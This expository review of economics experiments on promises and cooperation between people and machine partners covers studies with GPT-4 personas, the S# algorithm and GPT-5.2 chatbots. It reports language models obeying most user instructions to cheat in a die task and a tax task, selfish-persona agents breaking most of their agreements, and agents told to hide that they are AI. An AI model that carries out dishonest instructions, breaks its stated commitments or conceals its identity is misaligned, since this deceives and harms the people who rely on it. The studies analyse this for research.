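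Human and machine agents differed more in how often they complied with the requests. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. Four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Newer models have since replaced all four and may behave differently. A human agent who dislikes lying can provide a second check on dishonesty, after any reluctance of the person giving the instruction, but these models provided little of that check.

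Adding a general reminder about honesty somewhat reduced compliance with dishonest instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's instructions, reduced it the most. Köbis and colleagues consider this a poor general solution because whoever writes the ban must know in advance which lies a task makes tempting.

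## One-shot games with talking machines

Drivers are less willing to give way at a junction to a self-driving car than to a human driver, as Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) mention in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. People also treat machines differently in games played for money. The *machine penalty* is the drop in cooperation when a person knows that their partner is a machine rather than a human, in an otherwise identical game. Whether messages can remove this penalty depends partly on what causes it, and experiments without messages give some evidence on that.

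### The penalty when nobody can talk

In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play one-shot games with either a human or an AI partner. Participants expected AI partners to cooperate as much as humans, but they exploited the AI partners more and felt less guilty about it.

Distrust cannot explain this result. In the trust game without a die, the second player chooses between sharing the points and keeping all 100 after the first player has passed, so the choice does not depend on trusting the first player. Someone who would share with a human but keeps all 100 when playing with a machine must care less about what happens to the machine, or about how they treat it.

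If that is the main cause, a machine gains little by saying "I will cooperate", because people already expect it to cooperate. A conversation could still help by leading the person to make a promise of their own, or by making them more reluctant to let the machine down.

People may also exploit machines because they think nobody loses money. But in a large online experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), participants' choices still affected other people when ChatGPT made their partner's decisions in several two-player games. Participants were nevertheless less fair, less trusting and less trustworthy than when the partner decided, and they cooperated and coordinated less.

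The fall in trust and coordination suggests that expectations also matter. In a stag hunt, for example, even a selfish player hunts stag if they are confident enough that their partner will. Players who coordinate less with ChatGPT may be less sure what it will do, and a message could reduce that uncertainty.

The penalty also varies between countries. In their later trust game experiment, Karpus and colleagues found that people in the United States exploited machines more than they did humans, while people in Japan treated the two alike.

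### A promise from a robot, a box or an actress

Cominelli and colleagues tested whether a machine's promise makes people trust it. In their experiment, 162 students at the University of Pisa played the role of A in the trust game with the die. Each sat in a room with a humanoid robot, a talking box or an actress and heard one sentence. In half of the cases, the sentence contained a promise to roll. The participant then chose In or Out.

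There was no machine penalty in this experiment, as 80 per cent of participants chose In with the robot, 77 per cent with the box and only 60 per cent with the actress. The actress may have been an unusually unappealing human partner, since she wore the robot's wig and clothes and was told to show no facial expression. Choosing In also differs from the choice in which people exploit machines, because a person can rely on a machine to be fair without being willing to return the favour.

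Promises did not significantly change trust in any of the three partners. Cominelli and colleagues then grouped the participants by how human they had rated their partner on a seven-point scale. Among those who rated the actress as very human-like, 86 per cent chose In after a promise and 53 per cent after an empty message. For the robot, the figures were 100 and 85 per cent. The box's promises had no such effect.

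They explain this by an aversion to lying, which can lead B to keep a promise to roll. People know that humans often dislike lying, so they may believe a robot's promise to the extent that the robot seems human. They have little reason to think that a loudspeaker in a box minds lying.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a difference in the expected direction. The result for the actress had a *p*-value of 0.030, which would be about 0.06 in an ordinary two-sided test. The result for the robot was not significant even by the more lenient one-sided test (*p* = 0.097).

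The groups were also very small. The percentages for the robot fit a group of about 10 people who heard a promise and 13 who did not, two of whom chose Out. Those two people would then account for the whole effect. If promises made no difference, both would still end up in the group without a promise about three times in ten. A second test, which reshuffled the data at random, gave a *p*-value of 0.000 for the same comparison, which is hard to reconcile with such small groups.

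Another problem is that participants rated their partners after the game. Someone who has just decided to trust a robot may rate it as more human for that reason. The promise itself may also have changed the ratings. If so, the people who found the actress human after a promise were a different kind of people from those who found her human after "Good luck!". Of the participants who rated her as less human and heard a promise, only 37 per cent chose In. Cominelli and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and did not register any hypotheses in advance. A proper test of their explanation would vary how human the robot seems instead of sorting people by their impressions of it.

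### Three kinds of language model

Wang and colleagues let people hold a short conversation with the language model GPT-4, whereas the robot could only play recordings. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. If both players cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages in their own words.

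Some participants played with other people, and the rest played with agents that had one of three personas. The *cooperative* agents were told to care about both players' payoffs and assist the partner. The *selfish* agents were told to maximise their own payoff and ignore the partner's. The *fair* agents were told to value fairness and both players' interests, but to put their own somewhat first. All the agents were told to work out their ideal pair of moves and write a message persuading the partner to go along, but none were told to propose cooperation or to keep or break their word.

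In half of the sessions, participants knew from the start whether they were playing with humans or with "intelligent machines". The table shows what happened in these sessions when the two players had agreed to cooperate. The last column comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), and covers all games, including those without an agreement.

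| Partner | Partner broke the agreement | Participant broke the agreement | Participants' cooperation compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Cooperative agent | 0.0% | 68.2% | 16.9 points lower |
| Fair agent | 9.6% | 56.8% | 3.8 points lower |
| Selfish agent | 71.7% | 79.2% | 26.5 points lower |

Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as humans did. They drew 3.8 points less, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The agents that always kept their word did worse. The data do not rule out a penalty for fair agents, however. Plausible values run from 5 points more cooperation than in human pairs to 13 points less, which is as large as the difference between the fair and the cooperative agents.

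Participants agreed to cooperate in most games with all three kinds of agent: 87.5 per cent with fair agents, 81.1 per cent with cooperative ones and 79.7 per cent with selfish ones. Pairs of humans agreed about as often as people paired with cooperative or selfish agents.

The agents' statements of intention were almost useless as evidence, as theory predicts for promises in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative agents said in every game that they would cooperate. The fair agents said so in 99.9 per cent of games and the selfish agents in 99.4 per cent. Humans said so less often, in 83.3 per cent of cases.

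Participants could still learn what kind of agent they faced, because they saw their partner's move after each round and every agent in their session had the same persona. After three agreements, the chance that a participant had seen at least one broken was 98 per cent with selfish agents and 26 per cent with fair ones. The games were one-shot in that nobody met the same partner twice, but by the later rounds people were responding to the record of all the agents they had met as well as to the latest message.

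### Promises that people made to the machines

Participants broke their agreements more often with every kind of agent than with other people. This is surprising in the case of the cooperative agents, because a promise to them was the cheapest to keep. If the partner cooperates, defecting gains a player 10 points, and if the partner defects, it gains 30. When the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the average gain from breaking a promise is therefore

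10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 20*p*

Let *c* be how much it bothers a participant, measured in points, to break a promise and leave the partner worse off. The participant keeps the promise if *c* is larger than the gain from breaking it. With the rates in the table, breaking a promise gained participants 10 points with cooperative agents, 12 with fair agents, 19 with humans and 24 with selfish agents. If breaking a promise to a machine bothered people as much as breaking one to a human, they should have broken fewer promises to cooperative agents than to each other, because they gained less by doing so.

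Participants who knew these rates would have broken a promise to a human when *c* was below 19, and to a cooperative agent only when it was below 10. Yet 45 per cent broke their promises to humans and 68 per cent broke their promises to cooperative agents. For many people, *c* seems to be much smaller when the partner is a machine. This agrees with Karpus and colleagues' finding on guilt and suggests that the penalty affects promises as well as choices made without communication.

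Participants also broke more of their agreements with the fair agents (57 per cent) than with each other (45 per cent), a statistically significant difference. Overall cooperation was still nearly level, partly because people reached agreements with the fair agents more often, which made up for some of the broken ones.

The next table shows who gained from these agreements. It gives the average points per player once they had agreed to cooperate, assuming that the two players' decisions to keep or break the agreement were independent.

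| Partner | Participant's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 51 | 51 |
| Cooperative agent | 77 | 29 |
| Fair agent | 71 | 38 |
| Selfish agent | 46 | 41 |

Two players who both defect get 40 points each. The cooperative agents earned well below that, and even the fair agents earned slightly less, so it was mostly people who exploited machines in this experiment. But the selfish agents exploited the minority who trusted them. Participants who kept an agreement with a selfish agent earned about 27 points on average, while those who broke it earned about 51.

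For the agent, the fair persona was a better choice than the cooperative one, but it offered little protection against selfish agents that could send messages. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 agents play against each other. Fair agents cooperated with selfish ones in 44 per cent of games without messages and 77 per cent of games with them. Selfish agents also cooperated more with fair ones when messages were allowed, but still in only 35 per cent of games.

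### Why the fair agents did better

Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agents' success to *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop if the other side does not. They argue that people recognise this pattern from dealing with each other and apply the same norms to a machine that follows it. An agent that always cooperates seems less human, so people feel free to exploit it.

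Participants' guesses about each other support this to some extent. After the last round, they could earn 10 yuan (less than $2) by correctly guessing how often the others in their session had cooperated. The average guess was 54 per cent with fair agents, 39 per cent with cooperative agents, 37 per cent in human pairs and 22 per cent with selfish agents. These guesses predicted a person's own cooperation better than anything else in the questionnaires. However, people may have based their guesses partly on their own choices, as the participants in Dawes and colleagues' groups seem to have done. The average guess for fair agents was also too high. Participants kept an agreement in about 38 per cent of all games with them, and cooperating in every game without an agreement would have raised the total to only 50 per cent.

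Participants rated the cooperative agents 2.4 for trustworthiness on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair agents and −0.6 for other people. A developer who measured only trust would therefore have picked the agents that participants exploited most. The cooperative agents scored lowest for intelligence, at −0.1, while the fair agents, the selfish agents and humans all scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with machines, but perceived trustworthiness did not. This makes sense in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player has no reason to cooperate even if they trust their partner to.

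Wang and colleagues claim that breaking a few promises may increase cooperation. They fitted a curve relating each participant's cooperation to how often their agents had broken promises. Cooperation rises slightly, from 32 per cent when agents never broke a promise to a peak of about 37 per cent when they broke 18 per cent of their promises. It then falls to 19 per cent when agents broke 72 per cent of their promises, which was the selfish agents' average.

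Nobody varied the rate of broken promises while keeping the rest of the agent the same, so we can't tell from this curve whether the broken promises caused the extra cooperation. The fair agents also wrote different messages and had different instructions, and people may have cooperated more with them despite the occasional broken promise. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same fair agent and making it break one promise in ten in only one group.

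A more serious difficulty is that participants were not randomly assigned to the different kinds of partner, because each kind had its own sessions. The earlier version of the paper lists where the sessions were held.

| Partner | Participants knew what the partner was | Participants did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Kunming | Xi'an |
| Cooperative agent | Kunming | Taiyuan |
| Fair agent | Xi'an | Xi'an |
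| Selfish agent | Kunming | Taiyuan |

In both settings, participants played with the fair and the cooperative agents in different cities. When participants knew what their partners were, those who met fair agents in one of the two sessions were 25 years old on average and 78 per cent were women, whereas participants in the human pairs were about 21 and just under half were women. Some of the fair agents' advantage could come from differences in which students played with them.

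Two of the comparisons are more reliable. In Kunming, cooperation was 17 points lower with cooperative agents than with humans and 27 points lower with selfish ones, which is good evidence of a machine penalty that talk did not remove. In Xi'an, where the sessions took place on consecutive days, students did not know whether their partners were humans or machines, and their cooperation with humans and with fair machines differed by only 2 points. This supports the view that a fair language model can get as much cooperation as a human, at least when it is not labelled as a machine.

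The cooperative agents may also have failed because people never met them again. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60 to 80 per cent of participants committed to cooperating and then did so with a partner that kept its own commitments over several trials, whether that partner was a human or an AI. With more trials to come, participants could benefit from keeping a reliable partner. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a participant who cheated a cooperative agent met another one in the next round.

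### Messages that a machine writes for a person

A language model can also write messages for a human player. If this makes it easier to send promises, they may become more common but less informative to the receiver.

Suppose 50 of 100 senders intend to keep their word, and all 50 promise to cooperate. If 20 of the other 50 also promise, a receiver who gets a promise has a 71 per cent chance of dealing with an honest sender. If a language model makes promising so easy that 45 of the other 50 promise, the chance falls to 53 per cent. Receivers would then be right to trust a promise less, even though no sender had become less honest. Something similar may explain why the printed promises in Charness and Dufwenberg's second experiment did not make receivers more trusting.

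A sender may also feel less committed to words that a machine chose. Sellers in Stockholm, for example, lied less when they used their own words than when they used a ready-made sentence. If people find it easier to break a promise they did not write, receivers have a second reason to discount such promises.

### What participants knew and who was paid

Participants in these experiments were told different things about their partners. In Pisa, they could see whether they were facing a robot, a box or a woman. They were told that the machine followed its own rules and did not choose at random, but they could not know what those rules were. The robot chose according to a simulated mood, and it did pick at random when that mood was neutral. A promise from such a machine is almost no guide to what it will do, so participants who ignored it were not making a mistake.

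Wang and colleagues' participants knew less about how the machine worked, but they could compare its words with its moves up to ten times, while each participant in Pisa made a single choice. This may be why the kind of agent mattered so much in one experiment and the promise so little in the other. It also means that neither experiment measures how people respond to a promise from a language model they have never dealt with. The first round of Wang and colleagues' experiment would show this, but the published averages cover all ten rounds.

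Knowing that a partner is a machine seems to reduce cooperation in itself. When Wang and colleagues labelled the machines, cooperation with the cooperative agents was 17 points lower than in human pairs. The gap was 6 points when participants were told only that they were playing with "intelligent machines or humans", and it was significant in one statistical test but not in another. The students in the two conditions came from different cities, so the label may not explain the whole change. Participants were also fairly good at guessing what they were talking to, even though the agents were told not to reveal that they were AI.

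The experiments also differ in who received the machine's earnings. The actress in Pisa was paid according to her choices, but a robot cannot benefit from €14. Wang and colleagues do not mention anyone receiving the agents' points. A participant who broke a promise to a cooperative agent therefore left a program with 10 points instead of 70, and may have seen this as harming no one. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, another person bore the consequences, yet people still behaved worse towards ChatGPT than towards a human decision maker. When players cannot communicate, having a human receive the money is evidently not enough to make people treat a machine as well as they treat a person.

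It is unclear whether people who have talked with a machine would break fewer promises to it if they knew its winnings went to another person. A company's chatbot normally acts for somebody, so a person who breaks a promise to it takes money from its owner. An experimenter could test this by having people talk to the same language model and telling only half of them that another participant will receive its winnings. If that half broke fewer promises, people's behaviour towards Wang and colleagues' agents would overstate how badly they treat machines that represent someone.

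All of these experiments also leave out the chance of losing a partner's future cooperation, which matters most to a selfish player. When Anwar and Georgalos let people talk to a chatbot in a repeated game, people cooperated with it no less than with a human.

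## Repeated games with talking machines

In a repeated game, a person who cheats a machine has to play against it again, and the machine can respond with words, moves or both. S#, the program that Crandall and colleagues built, responds with ready-made phrases.

### How S# chooses moves and messages

Crandall and colleagues first compared 25 existing programs for playing repeated games. The best of them, S++, quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but S++ and a human partner cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds when they could not talk. Pairs of people who could not talk also failed to cooperate consistently. S# adds to S++ the ability to send messages and respond to its partner's proposals.

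Before the first round, S# works out a set of strategies for the whole game, which Crandall and colleagues call *experts*. The version that played people had 13. Five follow a fixed plan, such as both players cooperating in every round or taking turns to get the higher payoff. Another five use the same plans but punish a partner who departs from them. One of the remaining three learns how the partner plays and looks for the best reply.

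S# punishes a partner until the partner has earned less than they would have by following the plan. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A partner who defects on S# gets 5 points instead of 3. If both players then defect for one round, the partner has 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After another round of mutual defection, the partner has 7 instead of 9, so S# stops punishing and offers to cooperate again. S# gives up two rounds of cooperation to carry out this threat, whereas with grim trigger it would give up cooperation for the rest of the game.

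S# also has an *aspiration level*, the average payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable, and considers only experts that could earn at least this much. After following an expert for *m* rounds and earning *R* per round, it changes its aspiration level from *α* to

*λ*ᵐ*α* + (1 − *λ*ᵐ)*R*

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the level changes. If *α* is 3.5 in the game above, S# will not settle for mutual cooperation, which pays 3. Suppose it tries to get more, but the partner resists and S# earns only 1 point a round. With *λ*ᵐ at 0.8, the aspiration level falls to 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3, and S# can now choose an expert that cooperates.

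S# next checks whether any experts that meet the aspiration level also fit the partner's last proposal. If so, it chooses one of those. Otherwise, it chooses among all the experts that meet the aspiration level. It follows its choice for *m* rounds, updates the aspiration level and chooses again.

The chosen expert also determines which messages S# sends. With an expert that punishes, S# first proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it. It praises the partner for following the plan and complains if the partner departs from it. If the partner gained by departing, S# also announces a punishment. During the punishment, it sends phrases that express pleasure at the partner's losses. Afterwards, it sends a message of forgiveness and proposes the plan again. Because the phrases are about fairness, punishment and other things common to many games, Crandall and colleagues could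 use largely the same ones in every game.

Two more rules protect S# from partners who do not do what they propose. A partner could repeatedly propose mutual cooperation and then defect, so S# gives less weight to a partner's proposals the more often the partner fails to carry them out. S# also stops sending messages if the partner repeatedly ignores the partner's own proposals, because a partner who knows S#'s plans could exploit it.

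### Playing S# without knowing it

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played a total of 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 volunteers played a prisoner's dilemma and two other games with each other and with the algorithm S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or the algorithm. In some conditions, players could send messages chosen from a list of 19 phrases at the start of each round, and they saw their partner's messages only after sending their own.

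Talk doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. One reason was that pairs who could talk began to cooperate sooner.

S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, while people sent more praise. Even so, participants did not rate S# significantly differently from human partners on intelligence, clarity of intentions or usefulness of messages. They were also about as likely to think S# was human as to think a human partner was.

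S# also kept its word more often than people did, because its proposals come from the strategy it is following. Inverse quotes Crandall as saying that about half of the participants failed to follow through on their proposals at some point. Many people also defected after both players had started cooperating, and they nearly always lost points by doing so. Two copies of S# rarely did either, and they cooperated much more consistently than two people. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs could have done nearly as well if everyone had kept their word and continued cooperating once they had started, assuming their behaviour otherwise stayed the same.

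Because the participants did not know what kind of partner they had, these results cannot show how people treat a talking program when they know it is a program. They also do not establish whether messages helped S# because it could speak or because it could act on its partner's proposals. Speaking alone seems to help, since an early version that could speak but not respond earned substantially more in a block-sharing game when it could send messages.

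### Friendly, factual, rude and silent programs

*How AI Wins Friends and Influences People* (Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues, 2018) tested which kinds of message work best. The 96 participants in Abu Dhabi each played four repeated games of 50 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds or whether their partner was a person or a program. They could write anything that did not concern the players' identities. A computerised voice read the program's messages to them over headphones.

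Each participant played one game with each of four versions of a program. The friendly version followed advice from Dale Carnegie's book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, such as giving sincere praise and avoiding criticism. The factual version stated plans and events without emotion, and the rude one belittled its partner. The silent version took account of the partner's proposals but sent no messages. After punishing its partner, the friendly version might send "I'm really sorry I had to do that", the factual one "I punished u" and the rude one "THAT was exactly what the likes of u deserve".

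The program chose its moves by S#'s method for half of the participants and by a more lenient method, EEE#, for the others. After a partner exploited it, S# defected in the next round 76 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for EEE#.

The versions that spoke, even the rude one, earned more than the silent one and got more cooperation from people. The friendly and factual versions did about equally well, so warmth made no detectable difference. When the program spoke, it earned more with S#'s moves than with EEE#'s, because people had to cooperate with S# to do well but could often get away with exploiting EEE#. Participants earned more with EEE# but were not significantly keener to play with it again.

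When the agent played S#'s moves, people thought less of the rude and silent versions than of the others and were less keen to play with them again. A company that wants customers to return may therefore have a reason to avoid rude messages even if they increase cooperation within a single game.

In a second study, with 48 people at Brigham Young University in Utah, Oudah and colleagues removed the program's abilities to state plans and understand proposals. Without them, the friendly version did no better than the silent one on any measure, and the full friendly version did better than both. Most of the benefit of talking seems to have come from discussing plans rather than from the friendly tone. But because they removed both abilities at once, it is unclear whether people responded to the program stating its own plans or to it acting on theirs.

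### Six rounds with an AI or a person

In Yu-Leung Ng's experiment, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors*, each participant played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative AI, a non-cooperative AI, a cooperative human or a non-cooperative human. When the partner proposed cooperation in the first round, at least 80 per cent of participants responded cooperatively, whether the partner was an AI or a human.

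A fixed number of rounds gives selfish players less reason to cooperate. A selfish player who knows the sixth round is the last gains nothing by cooperating in it, because no later round can reward them. If both players will defect in the sixth round, cooperating in the fifth cannot earn a reward either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Experimenters can avoid this problem by leaving some chance of another round after each one.

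### A chatbot with and without conversation

Anwar and Georgalos used a game of this kind. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 234 participants, who each played 30 rounds over seven supergames. Three groups played with GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. One could not chat, one chatted before the first round of each supergame, and one chatted before every round. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which participants cooperated.

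| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round of each supergame | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 48.9 | 57.7 | 54.8 |
| AI, chat before first round | 84.1 | 91.5 | 84.0 |
| AI, chat before every round | 84.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
| Person, chat before every round | 76.3 | 82.8 | 80.0 |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one further point. In Konstanz, however, further chats between people added 11 points. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later chats with the chatbot mattered less because there was little to repair. The chatbot began almost every supergame by cooperating and rarely defected first, so when cooperation broke down, the participant had usually defected first.

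The chatbot played much the same way whether or not people could talk to it, so the rise in cooperation came from the participants. Without chat, they often defected against a partner that had started by cooperating. Even in the last three supergames, after meeting several cooperative chatbots, they cooperated in only 55 per cent of rounds. This probably cost them money. If the chatbot copied its partner's previous move, a participant who always defected would earn an average of 105 points per supergame, compared with 150 for one who always cooperated.

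A chat may have convinced participants that the chatbot would cooperate as long as they did, or it may have made them less willing to cheat it. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected the chatbot to do, so they cannot say which explanation is right.

When people chatted before every round, they cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with the AI than with another person (*p* = 0.051). Plausible values run from almost no difference to about 17 points, so a large machine penalty is unlikely under these conditions. In the last three supergames, the difference was only 3 points and could easily be due to chance.

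Both players cooperated in 83 per cent of rounds when a person played the AI and in 69 per cent when two people played. Together with the figures in the table, this means that when a participant cooperated, the chatbot also cooperated about 98 per cent of the time and a human partner about 90 per cent.

These figures also show that both sides benefited. Participants who chatted with the AI before every round must have earned at least 27 points a round on average, compared with about 26 in the human pairs. The chatbot must have earned at least 25, well above the 17 each player gets from mutual defection. Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents, by contrast, earned less than they would have from mutual defection.

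### What the chatbot and the participants said

Anwar and Georgalos classified what each speaker said before a decision using a program that searches for set phrases. On a test sample, the program's classification of the stated strategy matched that of human coders in 87 per cent of cases. The table shows the percentage of chats in which a speaker made each kind of statement.

| Statement | AI, one chat | Person to AI, one chat | AI, every round | Person to AI, every round | Person to person, every round |
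|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cooperate | 98 | 39 | 99 | 27 | 45 |
| Conditional offer to cooperate | 86 | 5 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat to punish | 96 | 11 | 64 | 2 | 0 |
| Question about strategy | 5 | 34 | 2 | 30 | 17 |
| Social or emotional remark | 9 | 18 | 7 | 19 | 9 |

The chatbot mostly stated rules, and people often asked about them. With one chat per supergame, the chatbot stated an identifiable rule for its later moves 98 per cent of the time, most often tit-for-tat, while participants did so 21 per cent of the time. People talking to each other cooperated in 76 per cent of rounds without making any threat or conditional offer that the program could detect, so threats were evidently not essential to cooperation.

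A selfish participant who learns of a rule like tit-for-tat can work out that cooperating will earn them more than defecting. This fits Oudah and colleagues' finding that plans matter more than friendliness. However, the chats also let participants ask questions and get used to their partner. An experimenter could separate these effects by having the same chatbot discuss only an unrelated topic with some participants, as some groups did in Dawes and colleagues' study.

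### Promises kept and threats dropped

Speakers who had conditionally offered to cooperate, and whose partner had not defected in the previous round, cooperated 94 per cent of the time with one chat per supergame and 98 per cent with a chat before every round. Threats predicted behaviour less reliably. In the every-round treatment, speakers made threats in 108 cases after their partner had defected in the previous round, but then defected in only half of those cases.

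These figures pool statements by people and by the AI, GPT-5.2, but nearly all of them came from the AI. It made about 95 per cent of the conditional offers when there was one chat, and 97 per cent of the threats when there was a chat before every round. The results are therefore mainly evidence about GPT-5.2, although Anwar and Georgalos conclude from them that people honour promises even when they make them to a machine. Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round stated an identifiable rule only 26 times and followed it in the next round 22 of those times, which is too few cases to show how well people keep their word to a machine.

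The human pairs provide a cleaner test of human promises, though only of promises made to other people. Participants cooperated 85 per cent of the time after promising to and 78 per cent of the time when they made no promise, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the threats that Anwar and Georgalos count as dropped may have applied only to future defections. After a participant defected, the chatbot could propose returning to cooperation and threaten to punish the next defection. If it then cooperated, it would have kept its word, but the threat would still count as dropped. Participants could also have talked the chatbot out of punishing them, since they chatted with it between defecting and the next move. Such renegotiation can undermine a threat even between selfish players.

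A chatbot that carried out only half of its punishments would be much easier to exploit. Suppose that it cooperates in the first round and then answers each defection with a defection only half of the time. A participant who always defects would earn 37 points in the first round and an average of 27 in each later one, or 145 points over a supergame of average length. Cooperating throughout would earn 150. If the chatbot punished every defection, always defecting would earn only 105. A person who discovered that the chatbot carried out only half of its threats would therefore have little financial reason to cooperate.

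### Working out strategies from choices

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies participants used. They started with a list of possible strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating, and assumed that each person followed one of them but occasionally made a mistake. They then found the mix of strategies that made the group's choices most likely.

Suppose people follow their strategy in 95 per cent of rounds. In a four-round supergame, the partner defects only in round 2, and the participant only in round 3. Tit-for-tat predicts all four of the participant's moves, so their probability under that strategy is 0.95⁴, or 0.81. A grim-trigger player would also have defected in round 4, while a player who always cooperates would not have defected in round 3. Under either of these strategies, the participant must have made one mistake, so the probability of the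 moves is 0.95³ × 0.05, or 0.04. The moves are therefore 19 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under either of the others.

If the partner never defects, all three strategies predict cooperation in every round, so the participant's choices cannot show which one the participant is using. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that this was often the case with the chatbot.

When participants chatted before every round, the most common strategy with the AI was to always cooperate, while with another person it was tit-for-tat. This difference may come from how the partners played rather than from greater trust in the AI, since participants who would have punished a defection had fewer opportunities to do so with the chatbot.

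### What the comparison with people can show

In the October version, Anwar and Georgalos conclude that the machine penalty disappears once people can talk. But their experiment had no human pairs who played without chatting, so it can't show that there was a penalty without talk. They point out that participants often defected on the silent chatbot even though it opened by cooperating, but people might have defected just as often on a silent human.

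The only human pairs for comparison are from Konstanz, where people without chat cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds, about half as often as people did with the silent chatbot. This is weak evidence that there was no penalty to remove, because the unreliable signals in Konstanz made cooperation riskier. The average payoff there was 27 instead of 30 for mutual cooperation, and 19 instead of 17 for mutual defection. As a result, the threshold for choosing grim trigger was 40 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in Anwar and Georgalos's game.

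The comparison with talk also has a weakness, because the chatbot returned cooperation more reliably than people did. This may have led people to cooperate more with it, and they might have cooperated even more with a human who behaved the same way. An experimenter could test this by having everyone play with the same chatbot and telling only half of them that it is an AI.

Comparisons with people also involve different laboratories and chat lengths. Pairs in Konstanz, for example, had less total time to chat than participants had with the chatbot. Anwar and Georgalos allowed more time because the chatbot took a while to reply, so it is hard to say how much more conversation the extra time allowed.

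### The earlier version of the study

In a March 2026 version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos reached less favourable conclusions about AI partners. They compared 126 people who could chat with GPT-5.2, either once per supergame or before every round, with Dvorak and Fehrler's participants in Konstanz. In the last three supergames, people cooperated with the AI in about 82 per cent of rounds. The Konstanz participants cooperated in 94 per cent of rounds after one chat and 99 per cent with a chat before every round. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI but do not come to trust it as they trust each other.

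In the October version, human pairs cooperated in only 80 per cent of rounds in the last three supergames, slightly less than people did with the AI. The gap in the March version therefore probably came from differences between the two experiments rather than from people's distrust of machines.

The two games were also less alike than the March version suggested. It gave 40 per cent as the threshold for choosing grim trigger in Anwar and Georgalos's own game, but that figure is correct only for the Konstanz game. The correct threshold for their game is 27 per cent, which should have made cooperation easier than in Konstanz, yet the human pairs in the October version cooperated less. Something else must have differed between the experiments, such as the participants or the way they chatted.

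The March version also reported that grim trigger was the most common strategy with the AI after a single chat, and interpreted this as caution. But its estimates were unstable. When people chatted with the AI before every round, the estimated share who always cooperated was 40 per cent across all supergames and 12 per cent in the last three. This change is hard to interpret because so few histories distinguish the strategies.

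The conclusions about conversation also changed. According to the March version, people exchanged fewer emotional and social messages with the AI than with each other. In the October version, participants who chatted before every round sent such messages in 19 per cent of their chats with the AI and 9 per cent of their chats with another person. The two versions classified messages differently, so the reversal may not be real, but the claim that people are colder towards the AI no longer has clear support.

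The October design is better because human and AI partners played with the same payoffs and the same rule about when to chat. Unlike the March version, it also includes people who could not talk to the AI, so it can measure how much talking to the AI changed cooperation.

In both versions, chatting before every round raised cooperation with the AI by only 0.6 percentage points compared with a single chat. It is less clear whether this is specific to machines, because the October version has no human pairs who chatted only once. The evidence that further chats help people cooperate with each other still comes from Konstanz.

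## Whether AI agents do what they say

GPT-5.2 usually cooperated in Lancaster after making a conditional offer to do so, while the agents that Wang and colleagues gave a selfish persona broke most of their agreements. Both promised to cooperate in almost every game, so a person could not have told from the promise alone which to trust. To decide whether to believe a machine's promise, people also need to know what connects it to the machine's moves.

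### What a machine's promise rests on

The argument for doubting AI agents' promises starts from the reasons people believe each other. People often keep promises they could safely break, partly because breaking a promise would make them feel guilty or lose self-respect. The prospect of those feelings also makes promises more informative, because it discourages people from making promises they plan to break.

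Nobody knows whether a language model feels anything like guilt when it breaks a promise, and a model trained on human writing can produce an apology either way. For the listener, it matters only whether promising makes the agent less likely to defect. If a program chooses both its message and its later move to earn the most points, the promise doesn't affect the move.

If both premises are true, a listener who believes machines as readily as people will sometimes be worse off. In the earlier example of 100 people playing B in the trust game, half of the 60 who would keep the money refused to lie, so a promise to roll meant a 57 per cent chance of a roll, enough for A to choose In. If the players were instead programs that made the same moves but had no dislike of lying, all 60 defectors would also promise to roll. The chance of a roll after a promise would fall to 40 per cent, and A should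 choose Out.

This conclusion holds only if nothing else links what the agent says to what it does. The agent's design, its training, its deployer's instructions and the payoffs could each create such a link.

### Four possible ties

Program design most directly affects whether an agent does what it says. S# takes its phrases from the strategy it is following, so they describe its actual plan. A language model typically writes a message in one step and chooses a move in another. It can read its own promise when it chooses, but nothing in its design forces it to act on that promise.

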